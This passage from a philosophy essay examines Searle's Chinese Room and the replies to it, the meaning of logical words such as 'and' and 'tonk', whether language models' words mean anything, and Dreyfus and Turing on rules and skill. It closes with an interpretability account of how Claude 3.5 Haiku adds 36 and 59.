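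Searle therefore does not support the premise that no conscious thought is mechanical. He accepts part of the hosting view, since he believes that a physical machine, the brain, carries thought, but he disagrees with its supporters about whether a program could ever be what makes a machine think. His conclusion is also weaker than the non-mechanical argument's, because it allows that a machine with the right causal powers might think while running a program.

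Searle's original 1980 paper on the Chinese room is about understanding and intentionality, and mentions consciousness only in passing. In 1984 he included consciousness in a list of things that involve more than syntax. By 2010 he was saying that the room showed that running a program is not sufficient for "consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that the 1980 argument does not directly support this later version. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Searle linked consciousness and intentionality because he came to identify a mind's own intentionality with conscious intentionality. Someone who rejects this link could accept everything in the 1980 paper and still think that a robot might be as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

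### A conscious man following rules

The man in the room is conscious the whole time. He understands his rules, which are in English, and he acts as he does because he understands them. He follows rules in the full sense, like the driver who reads the speed limit sign and slows down, so the case shows no conflict between consciousness and following rules. The only thing he lacks is the meaning of the Chinese symbols, which he could not learn by paying closer attention to their shapes.

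A computer "follows" its program only in the weaker sense that the stored program causes what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the computer, unlike the man in the Chinese Room, does not recognise that a string of symbols has a certain form and that a certain rule therefore applies.

Searle could say this means the computer understands even less than the man, who at least understands the rules. But the American philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it made the man a poor substitute for a computer. In 1991 Fodor argued that a system runs a program only if each symbol directly causes the next step, without anyone reading a rule and obeying it. On this view, the room does not run the program that a Chinese speaker's brain runs. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate criticism he had received. Fodor's condition seems too strict, since the people whose work Turing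 analysed carried out calculations by reading rules and obeying them.

### Deriving theorems without knowing it

Understanding a story is different from drawing a logical conclusion, but we can change the man's task. In 1948 Turing described a "paper machine" for playing chess, a list of instructions that a person could follow without knowing how to play, or even that the strings of letters and numbers stood for moves. Here is a similar example that uses logic instead of chess.

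The man receives three slips of paper. One has a star on it and another has a moon. The third has a star, a dot, a moon, a hook and a leaf, in that order. His book contains two rules:

- If you have two slips, you may write a new slip with the signs on one, then a dot, then the signs on the other.
- If a slip has a hook on it, and another slip has exactly the signs that come before the hook, you may write a new slip with the signs that come after the hook.

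The book also contains instructions for choosing between these rules, because without them he could keep joining slips forever. He joins the star and the moon with a dot. The new slip matches the symbols before the hook, so he writes a leaf on another slip and passes it out.

To the people outside, the star means "the valve is open", the moon means "the pump is running", and the leaf means "the tank is filling". The dot means "and", and the hook means "if … then". He has given them a conclusion that follows from the three premises they gave him.

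The man has valid output. His steps are also form-driven, because he wrote the leaf based on how the signs were arranged. If the third slip had ended with a crown, he would have written a crown, even if he had never seen that sign before. But he has no understanding of the premises, since he doesn't know that the star is about a valve or about anything else. He also lacks conscious grasp, because he is aware that the book allows him to write a leaf but not that the tank must be filling.

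He therefore passes the same two tests as the simple prover and fails the same two, although he is conscious of every step. This shows that making the prover conscious of its symbols would not by itself turn its work into logical thinking in the stronger senses. It does not refute the premise that all logical thinking is conscious thought, because consciousness might still be necessary.

Suppose a visitor tells him that the dot means "and" and the hook means "if … then", but doesn't explain the star, the moon or the leaf. He can look at his slips again and see that if the original three are true, the one with the leaf must be true too. He now consciously grasps that the conclusion follows, although he still doesn't know what it is about. He is in the same position as the child who works out that Pim is a dax.

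### What the rules for "and" and "if" fix

The visitor explained only two signs, and the man might have worked them out for himself. If the book also lets him separate two slips that he has joined with a dot, a logician who read these rules would recognise the dot as a sign for "and", but could never learn from them that the leaf was about a tank.

Some philosophers go further and say that the rules for a logical word give it its meaning. The German logician Gerhard Gentzen suggested something similar in the 1930s. He gave each logical word one kind of rule for introducing it into a proof and another for removing it, and he described the introduction rules as definitions of a sort.

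The rules for "and" determine its truth table if they never lead from truths to a falsehood. If A and B are both true, the joining rule gives "A and B", which must therefore be true. If "A and B" is true, the separating rule gives A and also gives B, so both must be true. "A and B" is therefore true when both parts are true and false in every other case, which is the standard truth table for "and".

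The rules for "if" don't determine its whole truth table. By modus ponens, "if A then B" cannot be true when A is true and B is false. A second rule allows anyone who has derived B from the assumption A to conclude "if A then B", so the conditional is true whenever B is. But the two rules don't determine whether the conditional is true when A and B are both false. A philosopher who thinks that the rules *are* the meaning can reply that "if" never needed a complete truth table.

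In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to make fun of the idea that we can give a word a meaning just by laying down rules for it. One of its rules lets us go from A to "A tonk B", just as we can go from A to "A or B". The other lets us go from "A tonk B" to B, just as we can go from "A and B" to B. So from "snow is white" we can derive "snow is white tonk pigs fly", and from that, "pigs fly". With "tonk" in the language, every statement follows from every other. Prior's point was that a word must already have a meaning that makes its rules correct.

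The American logician Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that when we introduce a word, we already have some idea of what follows from what, and the word's rules have to respect it. He required the addition to be conservative, meaning that it must not allow any new inferences between statements that don't contain the word. "Tonk" fails because it lets us infer "pigs fly" from "snow is white". "And" passes because joining two statements and separating them again gives us only the statements we started with. Belnap also thought that a word's rules should be complete enough that any two words with the same rules would be interchangeable.

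Belnap's answer is a good one, and it helps the hosting view because his tests concern only which formulas we can derive from which, not what the formulas mean. A machine's rules could therefore pass them whether or not the machine understood anything.

Searle could still object that the argument about "and" assumed that the rules preserve truth. The man in the room does not know that his slips can be true or false. If the people outside used the slips to list statements they reject, the same rules would fit "or", because anyone who rejects both A and B must reject "A or B", and vice versa. The dot is like the gate that computes AND or OR depending on which voltage we count as 1. Its rules make it mean "and" only for someone who asserts what is on the slips.

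So even logical words have a gap between syntax and meaning, but it seems smaller than the gap for "hamburger". Someone who makes claims, and who uses "and" according to its rules, has nothing more to learn about what "and" means. She doesn't need to have seen or heard about any object. By contrast, a person could learn that hamburgers are food, that restaurants sell them and that they sometimes burn, but all of this is true of other dishes too. For her word to be about hamburgers, she seems to need some connection with hamburgers, even if only through other people. A machine might therefore have a better claim to mean "and" by a symbol than to mean "it has rained" by P.

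### Putting the room inside a robot

The robot reply to Searle is meant to provide this connection. Its supporters put the computer inside a robot with a television camera for seeing and arms and legs for acting. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot's skull. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. In *Can Computers Think?* the robot picks up a hamburger, which causes the symbol for "hamburger" to arrive in the room. Searle still can't tell what the symbol means, because he doesn't know what caused it. He also says that by adding causal relations with the outside world, the reply's supporters concede that understanding takes more than a program.

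That concession is a problem for strong AI but not for the hosting view, whose supporters can say that a thinking machine needs both a suitable program and suitable connections with the world. Fodor took this line in 1980. He agreed that running the brain's program is not enough, but argued that Searle had shown only that one causal connection, through a little man in the robot's head, is the wrong one, and had concluded from this that none would work. Searle also seems to require too much, since a woman can think about a hamburger she sees without knowing how light from it affects her brain.

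Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, is closer to Searle. He considers robots that link words to objects and concepts through their interactions. He argues that each robot is still a purely syntactic device, and that the robots communicate successfully only by a standard that someone outside has set. If Müller is right, a robot needs its own goals as well as a camera before it can use a word rightly or wrongly.

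### The argument applied to language models

In 2001 the computer scientist Robert Damper dismissed the Chinese Room because he thought a program that could converse so well was science fiction. Large language models have made that objection obsolete. If Searle's argument is sound, it applies to them too, since he said it did not depend on the details of Schank's programs. A language model converts text into numbers and does arithmetic on them. With enough time and paper, a man could do the same arithmetic without finding out that the numbers stood for Chinese.

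Asking language models whether they understand does not help, because they could have learned to answer yes or no from what people have written about computers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ChatGPT answered in 2024 that it understood English words, and then, when asked about Searle, that it did not truly understand meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a sceptical view with a different argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They hold that a speaker's words have meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions in saying them, and that language models lack these intentions. Suppose Sita sees something in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Her statement still seems false, because she meant the animal. She need not have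 thought explicitly about her intention, as long as her concept of the animal led her to say the sentence.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing in a language model plays this part. A model converts "bat" into the same numbers whether the text is about the animal or the sports equipment. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text, and they can train a similar network on protein structures or brain scans, with nothing in its numbers to distinguish one kind of data from another. But a language model then adjusts the numbers for "bat" to fit the surrounding words, so a sentence about caves and one about cricket lead to different internal states, which weakens the first point. Whether such a state could be a concept of a bat depends partly on how models work inside. Searle's argument, by contrast, was meant to hold however a particular program works.

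The two philosophers also rely on the claim that language models learn only from text, which is no longer true of many systems called language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term broadly enough to include models that process images and commands for operating tools. A sceptic could repeat what Searle said about the robot's camera, that images only give the machine more symbols, but would then also have to answer Fodor.

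Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen defended the opposite view in 2024. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe Mandelkern and Linzen's example of Lucy, who had never heard of Peano until she read on an unreliable website that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She repeats this to her teacher. Her only belief about Peano is false, because Gödel proved it, but she is still talking about Peano, since she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's word "Peano" can refer to Peano too, because models also get their words from people who use them meaningfully.

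Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's condition that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it for the same person as the speaker she heard it from. A man who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this, and suggested that the intention could be very slight. They see no clear argument that language models can or can't have it.

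Searle could accept that a model's words refer to things. The symbols in his room are real Chinese, and some early critics said this made them meaningful whatever the man knew. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he replied that this meaning is only derived, because it depends on the minds of Chinese speakers. A language model's sentences might be about Peano in the same derived way. But that would not be understanding, which requires the sentences to mean something to the model itself.

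In *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, Choi (2026) attacks Searle's premise about syntax. People outside the room could ask for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list all the answers. The book must therefore contain a method of multiplication that works for numbers its writer never considered. Even a table of replies to every possible 100-word conversation, using a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would need 10⁴⁰⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

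Choi says a system knows a subject if the number of independent answers it can give grows without limit while its own description stays the same length. Choi takes meaning to be a selection and ordering of operations that gives correct results. On this view, syntax is sufficient for meaning wherever we can specify what counts as correct, as we can in arithmetic. Choi does not discuss consciousness.

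Choi is right that the room's arithmetic would have to be form-driven, unlike the replies of Block's jukebox-like machine. A clever man might work out from the rule book that he was multiplying, just as he might work out that the dot meant "and", so arithmetic may be another subject in which the gap between syntax and meaning is small. But he could multiply correctly for years without noticing that the symbols were numerals. The room would meet Choi's definition whether or not he noticed, so the definition does not capture what Searle meant by understanding.

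In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) thinks that whether a language model understands is a less important question than where its words get their meaning. On this account, making a claim means taking on a commitment. Other people can ask the speaker for reasons, and she may have to withdraw the claim. When people use a language model, only they have such commitments. They decide whether its output is correct and are responsible for what they do with it. Fenoglio argues that a more capable model would be in the same position, because it lacks a standing among speakers, not an ability. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give machines this standing.

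This is a reasonable account of who is responsible for a model's output, but a less convincing account of reasoning. A young child who works out that Pim is a dax has drawn a conclusion, even if she does not yet have to defend her claims or answer for their consequences.

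## The memorised rule book and the systems reply

The man in the Chinese Room works from a large ledger of rules, with pencils and scratch paper for his calculations and "data banks" of Chinese symbols. According to the systems reply, the man does not understand the stories, but the whole system that includes him and this equipment does. Searle heard this reply at Berkeley, his own university.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Georges Rey compared the man to a computer's central processing unit, the part that carries out instructions. The same processor may run a chess program and a payroll program, and nobody expects the processor by itself to know about chess or wages.

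Searle was embarrassed to have to answer the systems reply at all. He thought that only someone in the grip of an ideology could believe that a man who doesn't understand Chinese might, together with some bits of paper, make up something that does.

### Crowds that compute

Other writers had already imagined people doing the work of a computer's parts. In 1961 Anatoly Mickevich, writing as A. Dneprov, published a story about 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium. For four hours each student does a small calculation on binary numbers from a neighbour and passes the result on. They learn the next day that together they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The hero concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

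In 1978 Ned Block imagined the whole population of China doing the work of a brain. Each citizen has a list of telephone numbers and calls them whenever his own phone rings. The pattern of calls matches the neural activity of someone in pain. Block asked whether the population as a whole could plausibly be in pain if no citizen was.

Most people find that hard to believe, but the philosopher David Cole gave a reason to distrust this reaction. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and knew that it was being doused with chemicals and squirting them at its neighbours. The neurons would find it incredible that their work produced someone who understood English, but they would be wrong. Cole's example shows that how things seem to a part is poor evidence about the whole, though it doesn't show that the stadium understands Portuguese.

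### The man who memorises the book

Searle answers the systems reply by removing everything except the man. The man memorises the rules and the data banks and does all the calculations in his head. He no longer needs the room and can work outdoors. He still understands no Chinese, and since everything in the system is now in him, Searle concludes that the system doesn't understand Chinese either.

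If the man and the system were now the same thing, this would follow at once. But the man also speaks English, remembers his childhood and wonders when he can stop for lunch, and none of this belongs to the system for answering Chinese questions. Searle himself says that the system is "just a part of him". His argument is then:

1. The man who has memorised everything does not understand Chinese.
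2. The system is part of the man.
3. If a person does not understand something, no part of that person understands it.
4. Therefore the system does not understand Chinese.

Searle never states premise 3. It amounts to saying that whatever a part of a person understands, the person understands too.

Damper has doubts about premise 1. Nobody could perform such a feat of memory, so nobody, including Searle, knows what it would be like. Damper learned his multiplication tables by rote as a child, and the more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication. But he admits that a teacher was helping him to understand, whereas nobody even tells Searle's man that he is answering questions. A man who wandered about among Chinese speakers would probably pick up some Chinese, but he would learn it by watching what people did, not from his rules. Searle can fairly ask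 us to imagine that the man doesn't pick up any.

The Stanford Encyclopedia finds some support for Searle in a later idea of Andy Clark and David Chalmers, that a mind can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, who makes up for a failing memory with a notebook. If writing things down can preserve an ability, then memorising the rule book should give the man any ability that the room had. The comparison isn't close, though, because Otto acts on what his notes mean, while the man learns from his rules only which character to write next. The Chinese answers could be full of information he can't use.

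### Whether a person can do whatever his parts can do

Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, treats the original argument and the memorisation answer separately. The original argument is that the system cannot understand because the man cannot, and Copeland thinks this is plainly invalid. A company's cleaner may never have sold pyjamas to Korea, but it doesn't follow that the company hasn't. Damper objects to a similar example of Copeland's on the grounds that company law creates firms to act for people, so a firm is quite unlike the room. That is true, but the example only has to show that an argument of this form can have a true premise and a false conclusion. A choir would also show this, since it can sing in four-part harmony although no single singer can.

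The memorisation answer is valid, but it depends on premise 3. To show that the premise is false, Copeland imagines that AI researchers have kidnapped a man and imprinted a program on a small area of his cortex, the outer layer of the brain, without damaging any of his abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, which deals with statements about the past and future. The man watches the formulas appear on a screen, but they mean nothing to him, and he cannot prove the theorems even though part of him can.

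Searle could insist that the man can prove the theorems, since part of him can. But the man says that he can't, and Searle needs us to believe such reports, because his own argument relies on the man outdoors being right when he says that he doesn't understand Chinese.

Searle would do better to say that proving theorems, as the patch of cortex does it, requires only valid output and steps driven by form. He could agree that a part of a person may meet these requirements, and apply premise 3 only to understanding. Copeland doubts that any such restriction will work, because he thinks the principle fails for every ability once a part of a person has its own inputs from the world and its own outputs to it.

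Searle's other views also make the restriction hard to defend. He sees nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English, and he thinks that understanding comes from the causal powers of brains. If the kidnappers gave the patch of cortex whatever powers a Chinese speaker's brain has, Searle would have no obvious reason to say that the patch could understand Chinese only if its owner did. He could still say that memorising a program gives no part of a man those powers, but he needed the Chinese Room to establish that claim about what programs can do.

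Searle later extended his argument to neural networks, in which many simple units excite and inhibit one another. He imagined a gym full of men who speak only English and do the work of the units and their connections. In Copeland's more detailed version, the men hand one another green tokens for excitation and red ones for inhibition, and a trainer shouts changes to the lists that specify how many tokens each man gives to whom. No man in the gym learns Chinese. Copeland objects that it doesn't follow that the gym as a whole, or the network it simulates, understands no Chinese. Searle himself holds that a simulation can lack what the original has, as simulated lactation produces no milk. So the gym might not understand Chinese even if the network did.

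### A second mind in the same head

Some critics think that any understanding would belong to a further mind, which exists because the program is running and is distinct from both the man and the whole system. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the virtual mind reply and reports that Marvin Minsky, and also Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher, suggested it as soon as Searle's paper appeared. Similarly, a video game console might run one character who is clever and speaks Chinese and another who is stupid and speaks only English, while the console itself would be neither clever nor stupid.

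In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) calls the two minds Mr Hyde, the man who carries out the process in his head, and Dr Jekyll, the process itself. Everyone agrees that Mr Hyde does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy thinks that Dr Jekyll does, "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met". In Stevenson's story the two men take turns with one body, whereas here Hyde works continuously and Jekyll exists only because of that work.

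The arrangement was an ordinary one to McCarthy, a computer scientist. In a letter to *Scientific American*, McCarthy (1990) compares it to a computer running one program that interprets another, written in a higher-level language. He thinks Searle has confused the abilities of programs at different levels. If the simple prover were written in such a language, the interpreting program would contain instructions for comparing and copying characters, but the rule of modus ponens would be in the prover. The rule's absence from the interpreting program would not show that the computer was unable to apply it.

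Cole develops the reply by asking what a real conversation with the room would be like. A program that could talk about anything, unlike Schank's, would have to answer "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What is your attitude toward Mao?" The answers would not give Searle's own height, address or opinion, and his beliefs and memories would not affect them. Cole concludes that if anyone understands these questions, it is someone other than Searle.

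Cole then imagines that the same program answers questions in Chinese and in Korean. The answers in the two languages express different memories and beliefs, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. One mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so there seem to be two minds. The man in the room can't be identical to both, and there is no reason to identify him with one rather than the other. Cole infers that a mind is more abstract than the physical system that produces it.

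This is a good argument about whose minds they would be if there were any, but it is weaker evidence that there are any. A novelist can write letters from two characters who have incompatible beliefs and can't read each other's language, and nobody thinks she has created two people. Cole could answer that the novelist's letters make sense because she understands both sets, whereas the man understands neither set of answers. But Searle could credit the answers to the programmers, as Block did with Blockhead's clever remarks. That explanation is convincing if the programmers thought of every answer in advance, but less so if they wrote general rules and the answers surprise them.

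### Searle's objections

Searle had considered a similar suggestion in 1980, that the man might contain a subsystem for English and a subsystem for Chinese, which have little to do with each other. He replied that the two are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, knows that it is answering questions, and makes inferences from what the story says. The Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". Searle added that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, because the man handles the Chinese symbols by following rules in English.

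This accurately describes what the man knows. But supporters of the virtual mind reply think he is the wrong person to ask, so they won't accept how the work seems to him as a description of what the Chinese subsystem knows. It also doesn't matter much that one subsystem depends on the other, because the prover depends completely on the program that interprets it and still applies a rule that program doesn't contain.

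Searle also accuses his opponents of begging the question. He says their only reason for believing in a subsystem that understands Chinese is that the man could pass the Turing test in Chinese. His example was meant to show that two systems could pass the test although only one understood, so insisting that both must understand because both pass does not answer it.

Searle is right about anyone who simply asserts that the system understands. Copeland agrees, avoids the assertion himself, and even thinks that Schank's program understood nothing. But a critic who wants to show only that Searle has not refuted strong AI can leave open whether the system understands.

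Searle's last objection is that the systems reply would put minds in too many places. At one level of description, his stomach processes information, and it runs any number of programs. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, then stomachs, hearts and livers understand things too. Someone might answer that the stomach takes in food, whereas the Chinese system takes in information. Searle replies that the characters contain no more information for the man than his lunch does, and that outsiders could treat what goes into and out of his stomach as information.

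However, supporters of strong AI believe that the *right* program is enough, not that any program is. If people read a stomach's states as Chinese, the stomach still would not give sensible answers to whatever they asked next. Block made the same point about Searle's wall.

McCarthy is a better target for Searle, because he had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle says that a science of the mind has to begin from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't. McCarthy answers that it is useful to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat only when this is the best way to express what someone knows about it. A parent might tell a child that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so that it turns off the furnace. He compares this to counting 0 and 1 as numbers, although nobody would need a number system if no set had more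 than one member. This is a sensible defence of talking about thermostats as if they had beliefs, but it gives no reason to think that "too hot" means anything to the thermostat.

### Harnad, Penrose and the second mind

Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) debated the reply at length in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. Stevan Harnad, a psychologist, defended Searle, while the computer scientist Donald Perlis defended the idea of a second mind.

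Harnad grants that Searle's argument is not a proof, because it is logically possible that a man who memorised the program would acquire a second conscious mind, as in multiple personality. But Harnad finds this wildly implausible, since multiple personality usually has causes like childhood abuse, and no one has developed it by learning rules. He thinks a theory with such an implausible consequence is probably false.

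Perlis replies that the supposedly implausible consequence is what the theory claims. Its supporters believe that a mind can exist at a higher level than the processes that produce it, so they would expect the man to be unaware of the second mind, just as they would if he were one of Cole's neurons. They therefore predict that he will say he understands nothing. Perlis is right about this, but his opponents predict the same thing, so the man's statement doesn't favour either side.

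Harnad also objects that people read the symbols as one side of a sensible conversation, seem to find a mind in them, and forget that they supplied the meaning themselves. He calls this getting lost in a "hermeneutic hall of mirrors". We can also interpret a simulated fire as a fire, but it burns nothing. He recommends translating the symbols into a code that nobody can read, then crediting them with meaning only so far as they have the right causal connections to the things they are meant to be about.

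He also asks whether a virtual mind inside him understands the mathematics that he does by rote. The woman who divided 7,406 by 23 was working by rote, and it would be absurd to suppose that a second mind in her head understood why the answer was 322. Perlis could agree, because the woman's method of division has no beliefs or memories and could not answer questions about itself. The example shows only that some programs do not produce a mind, which nobody in the debate denied.

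Patrick Hayes, another computer scientist, thought Searle's argument failed for a different reason. He thought the man does not really run the program, because he can always decide to have a nap instead. Perlis pointed out that computers interrupt their programs too, and Block said that deciding to obey some rules is one way of becoming a mechanism that obeys them. Hayes's suggestion is close to Fodor's and seems too strict for the same reason.

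But Hayes also asked what would happen if someone asked the man, in Chinese, what he had in his left trouser pocket. Perhaps his hand would move down to find out, and he would not know why. Harnad answers that the Turing test requires only symbols in and symbols out, and that finding out what is in a pocket requires real connections between symbols and objects. The program that Searle's man memorised has no such connections. If there is a second mind in his head, it can't see through his eyes or feel with his hand. If someone shouted "Fire!" in Chinese, the man would give a suitable reply but stay where he was. A supporter of the second mind can add these connections, but she would then be defending a mixture of the systems reply and the robot reply.

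Roger Penrose, who rejects computational accounts of the mind partly because of Gödel's theorem, also rejects the second mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he imagines a room the size of India in which Indians do the processing. He finds it very implausible that carrying out a program could create a disembodied understanding that made no impression on the consciousness of the person doing the work. Cole's example of conscious neurons is a fair answer, since Cole's understanding of English would make no impression on them either. But we don't know that programs produce understanding, as we do with brains, so Penrose is entitled to his doubts, although the size of the room doesn't strengthen them.

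### Whether a system can infer when its operator does not

*Block's Reply*, a page of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, explains that Block divides the systems reply into a negative and a positive claim. The negative claim is that a man's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the system he belongs to fails to understand it. Copeland's arguments support this claim, which is enough to block Searle's inference whether or not the man has memorised the rule book. The positive claim is that the system does understand Chinese. The negative claim doesn't support this, and the virtual mind reply shows at most that it is possible.

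We can ask the same two questions about inference. Suppose the man who derived a leaf from a star and a moon, without knowing that these signs were about a valve, a pump and a tank, has memorised his small rule book. He looks at his slips and thinks, "I may write what comes after the hook if I have a slip with the signs that come before it. I have one. So I may write a leaf." This is logical reasoning in all four senses. He understands it, and he is aware that the conclusion follows. But his reasoning is about slips of paper, and he has not inferred that the tank is filling.

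His reasoning about the slips can be good when the derivation he carries out about the tank is bad, and vice versa. Suppose someone had taught him the fallacious rule, so that he writes the signs *before* the hook whenever he has a slip with the signs that come after it. He would apply this rule as intelligently as before, but the conclusions he handed out about the valve and the pump would no longer follow from the premises. Conversely, he might misunderstand what the book permits and write the right sign for a bad reason.

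The system does not need a single operator. One man could join slips with dots, a second could look for hooks, and a third could copy out the signs that come after them. Each would know only his own job, and a leaf would still come out because of the form of the three premises. Calling this derivation form-driven describes how the whole arrangement responds to its inputs. So in the two weaker senses, a system can think logically about a tank even though none of the people in it does.

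Memorising the rules does not produce understanding, because the star still refers to a valve only for the people outside.

Conscious grasp seems to require somebody who has it. Perlis imagined a man who follows rules about dots on a screen and, without knowing it, produces brilliant chess. Perlis said that chess was being played, though not by the man. Harnad denied that chess was being played at all, because chess requires a player and he thought there was "nobody home" in this case. People who accept Boghossian's taking condition should say something similar about inference. If nobody takes the state of the valve and the pump to support the conclusion about the tank, there has been a derivation but no inference in Boghossian's sense.

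The man following the rules is conscious, but he is not the one who concludes that the tank is filling. A processor could replace him and produce the same derivation, so his consciousness doesn't make the system conscious. Nor does his ignorance of what the derivation means show that the system is unconscious, since an engineer can conclude that a tank is filling even though none of her neurons understands what a tank is. Searle accepts that her brain can do this but denies that running a program could, and the example of the memorised rule book gives him no new reason to deny it.

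## A language model that adds inexactly on exact hardware

The man who memorised the rule book follows exact rules at every step. Much human thought seems nothing like that. A chess master glances at a position and sees the right move, but may be unable to state any rule that leads to it.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the best-known case against computers on these grounds. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe five stages in learning a skill, from novice to expert. A novice driver who has been told to change gear at certain speeds does so even when going up a steep hill. With experience he begins to notice things the rule left out, such as the sound of the engine, and as an expert he changes gear when it feels right. The brothers also report an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, had to add up numbers he heard at about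 one per second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Although the sums occupied his attention, Kaplan more than held his own.

In the Dreyfuses' account, the novice consciously follows rules. A novice driver thinks about his speed and the rule for the next gear, while an expert changes gear as he talks to his passenger. Kaplan's sums were the conscious, rule-governed part of what he was doing. The account therefore contrasts rules with skill, not with consciousness. If the account is right, the premise that no conscious thought is mechanical is false of novices.

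Dreyfus's work suggests a different argument, that no computer can have an expert's skill because computers act only by rules and experts do not. Turing answered an argument much like this before Dreyfus published anything on the subject.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) agrees that nobody could write down what a person should do in every situation. A rule may tell drivers to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but a fault could turn on both lights at once. Stopping is probably safest, but that may cause problems later.

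Turing then reconstructs the argument he thinks people base on this. If people ran their lives by a complete set of rules of conduct, they would be no better than machines. Nobody has such a set, so people are not machines. The reasoning is invalid. If Rex were a dog, he would be an animal, but it does not follow that he is not an animal if he is not a dog, since he may be a cat.

Turing suspects that people miss the flaw because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can act on and be conscious of, such as "Stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature as it applies to the human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing thinks that any machine is regulated by laws of behaviour. If people had no such laws, they would not be machines, so the argument becomes valid when "laws of behaviour" replaces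 "rules of conduct". But the premise that people have no such laws is much harder to support. We can easily convince ourselves that no rule book covers every fault in a traffic light, but only scientific observation can find laws of behaviour, and we could never be sure that we had searched enough.

Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict its answer to a number they had not tried. An observer might have wrongly concluded that the machine followed no rule.

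Dreyfus could accept all this. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he points out that planets do not solve differential equations as they go round the sun, although we use such equations to describe their motion. A chess expert's brain may also obey physical laws without containing any rules about chess. This is a good objection to researchers who assumed that expertise must consist of rules they could write into a program. But it does not rule out a machine whose parts obey exact laws although nobody has given it rules for the task. A language model is such a machine. Its developers write exact instructions for adjusting billions of numbers during training, but none for doing a sum.

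### Two kinds of mistake

Some people have the opposite worry, that a machine would be too logical to think as we do. Turing discusses the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, and thinks it confuses two kinds of error. An error of functioning occurs when a mechanical or electrical fault makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine's output means something false. A machine in perfect working order can still make an error of conclusion, for example by typing "0 = 1" repeatedly. A machine might also draw general conclusions from observations, and Turing expects any method of doing this to go wrong occasionally.

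The simple prover with the fallacious rule makes errors of conclusion without an error of functioning. A sign error by an OpenAI model led the company to withdraw three mathematical manuscripts. Unless a chip failed at that moment, this was also an error of conclusion without an error of functioning.

Marvin Minsky gives an older example in *Must Machines Be Logical?*, a page of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986). Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing "machine" had to be a fraud because it sometimes lost. He thought a real machine would be perfectly logical and could never make a mistake. The machine was a fraud, with a man hidden in the cabinet, but Poe's argument was bad. Minsky replies that we can use logical language to describe illogical reasoning, so a machine whose parts work logically need not behave logically.

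Minsky also doubts that people often use logic to solve problems or get new ideas. He thinks they usually reach their conclusions in other ways and then use logic to tidy them up, check them and persuade others. On this view, a machine that only made deductions would be a poor model of human thought, perhaps worse than one that found its answers by untidy methods.

The American cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter applied the distinction between levels to the brain. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he describes a neuron as firing whenever its incoming signals add up to more than its threshold. The neuron never gets this sum wrong, and even a dying neuron obeys the laws of physics, yet the person it belongs to can be badly wrong about almost anything. Real neurons are noisier than this description suggests, but the noise obeys physical laws too. A schoolboy can therefore write that 36 and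 59 make 85 without anything in his brain breaking a law of physics.

### How a model gets ninety-five

A processor can add 36 and 59 with a small number of gates, but a language model running on it does not normally add them this way. To produce each piece of text, the processor does an enormous number of multiplications and additions on the numbers that encode the model and the text so far. The model's answer to 36 + 59 is the result of all this other arithmetic.

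In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024, completes "36+59=". The model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum. In this path, a component that responds to adding something near 57 feeds another that responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a component for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. There, a component that responds to a number ending in 9 feeds one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths make 95 the most likely answer.

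The estimate of 92 is slightly wrong, but it doesn't need to be exact. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate that is off by less than five will pick out the right one. 95 is three away from the estimate, while 85 is seven away. A person could turn the method into a proof: the sum is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, so it must be 95. The model's estimate has no such sharp limits, but the example shows how inexact steps can reliably lead to an exact conclusion.

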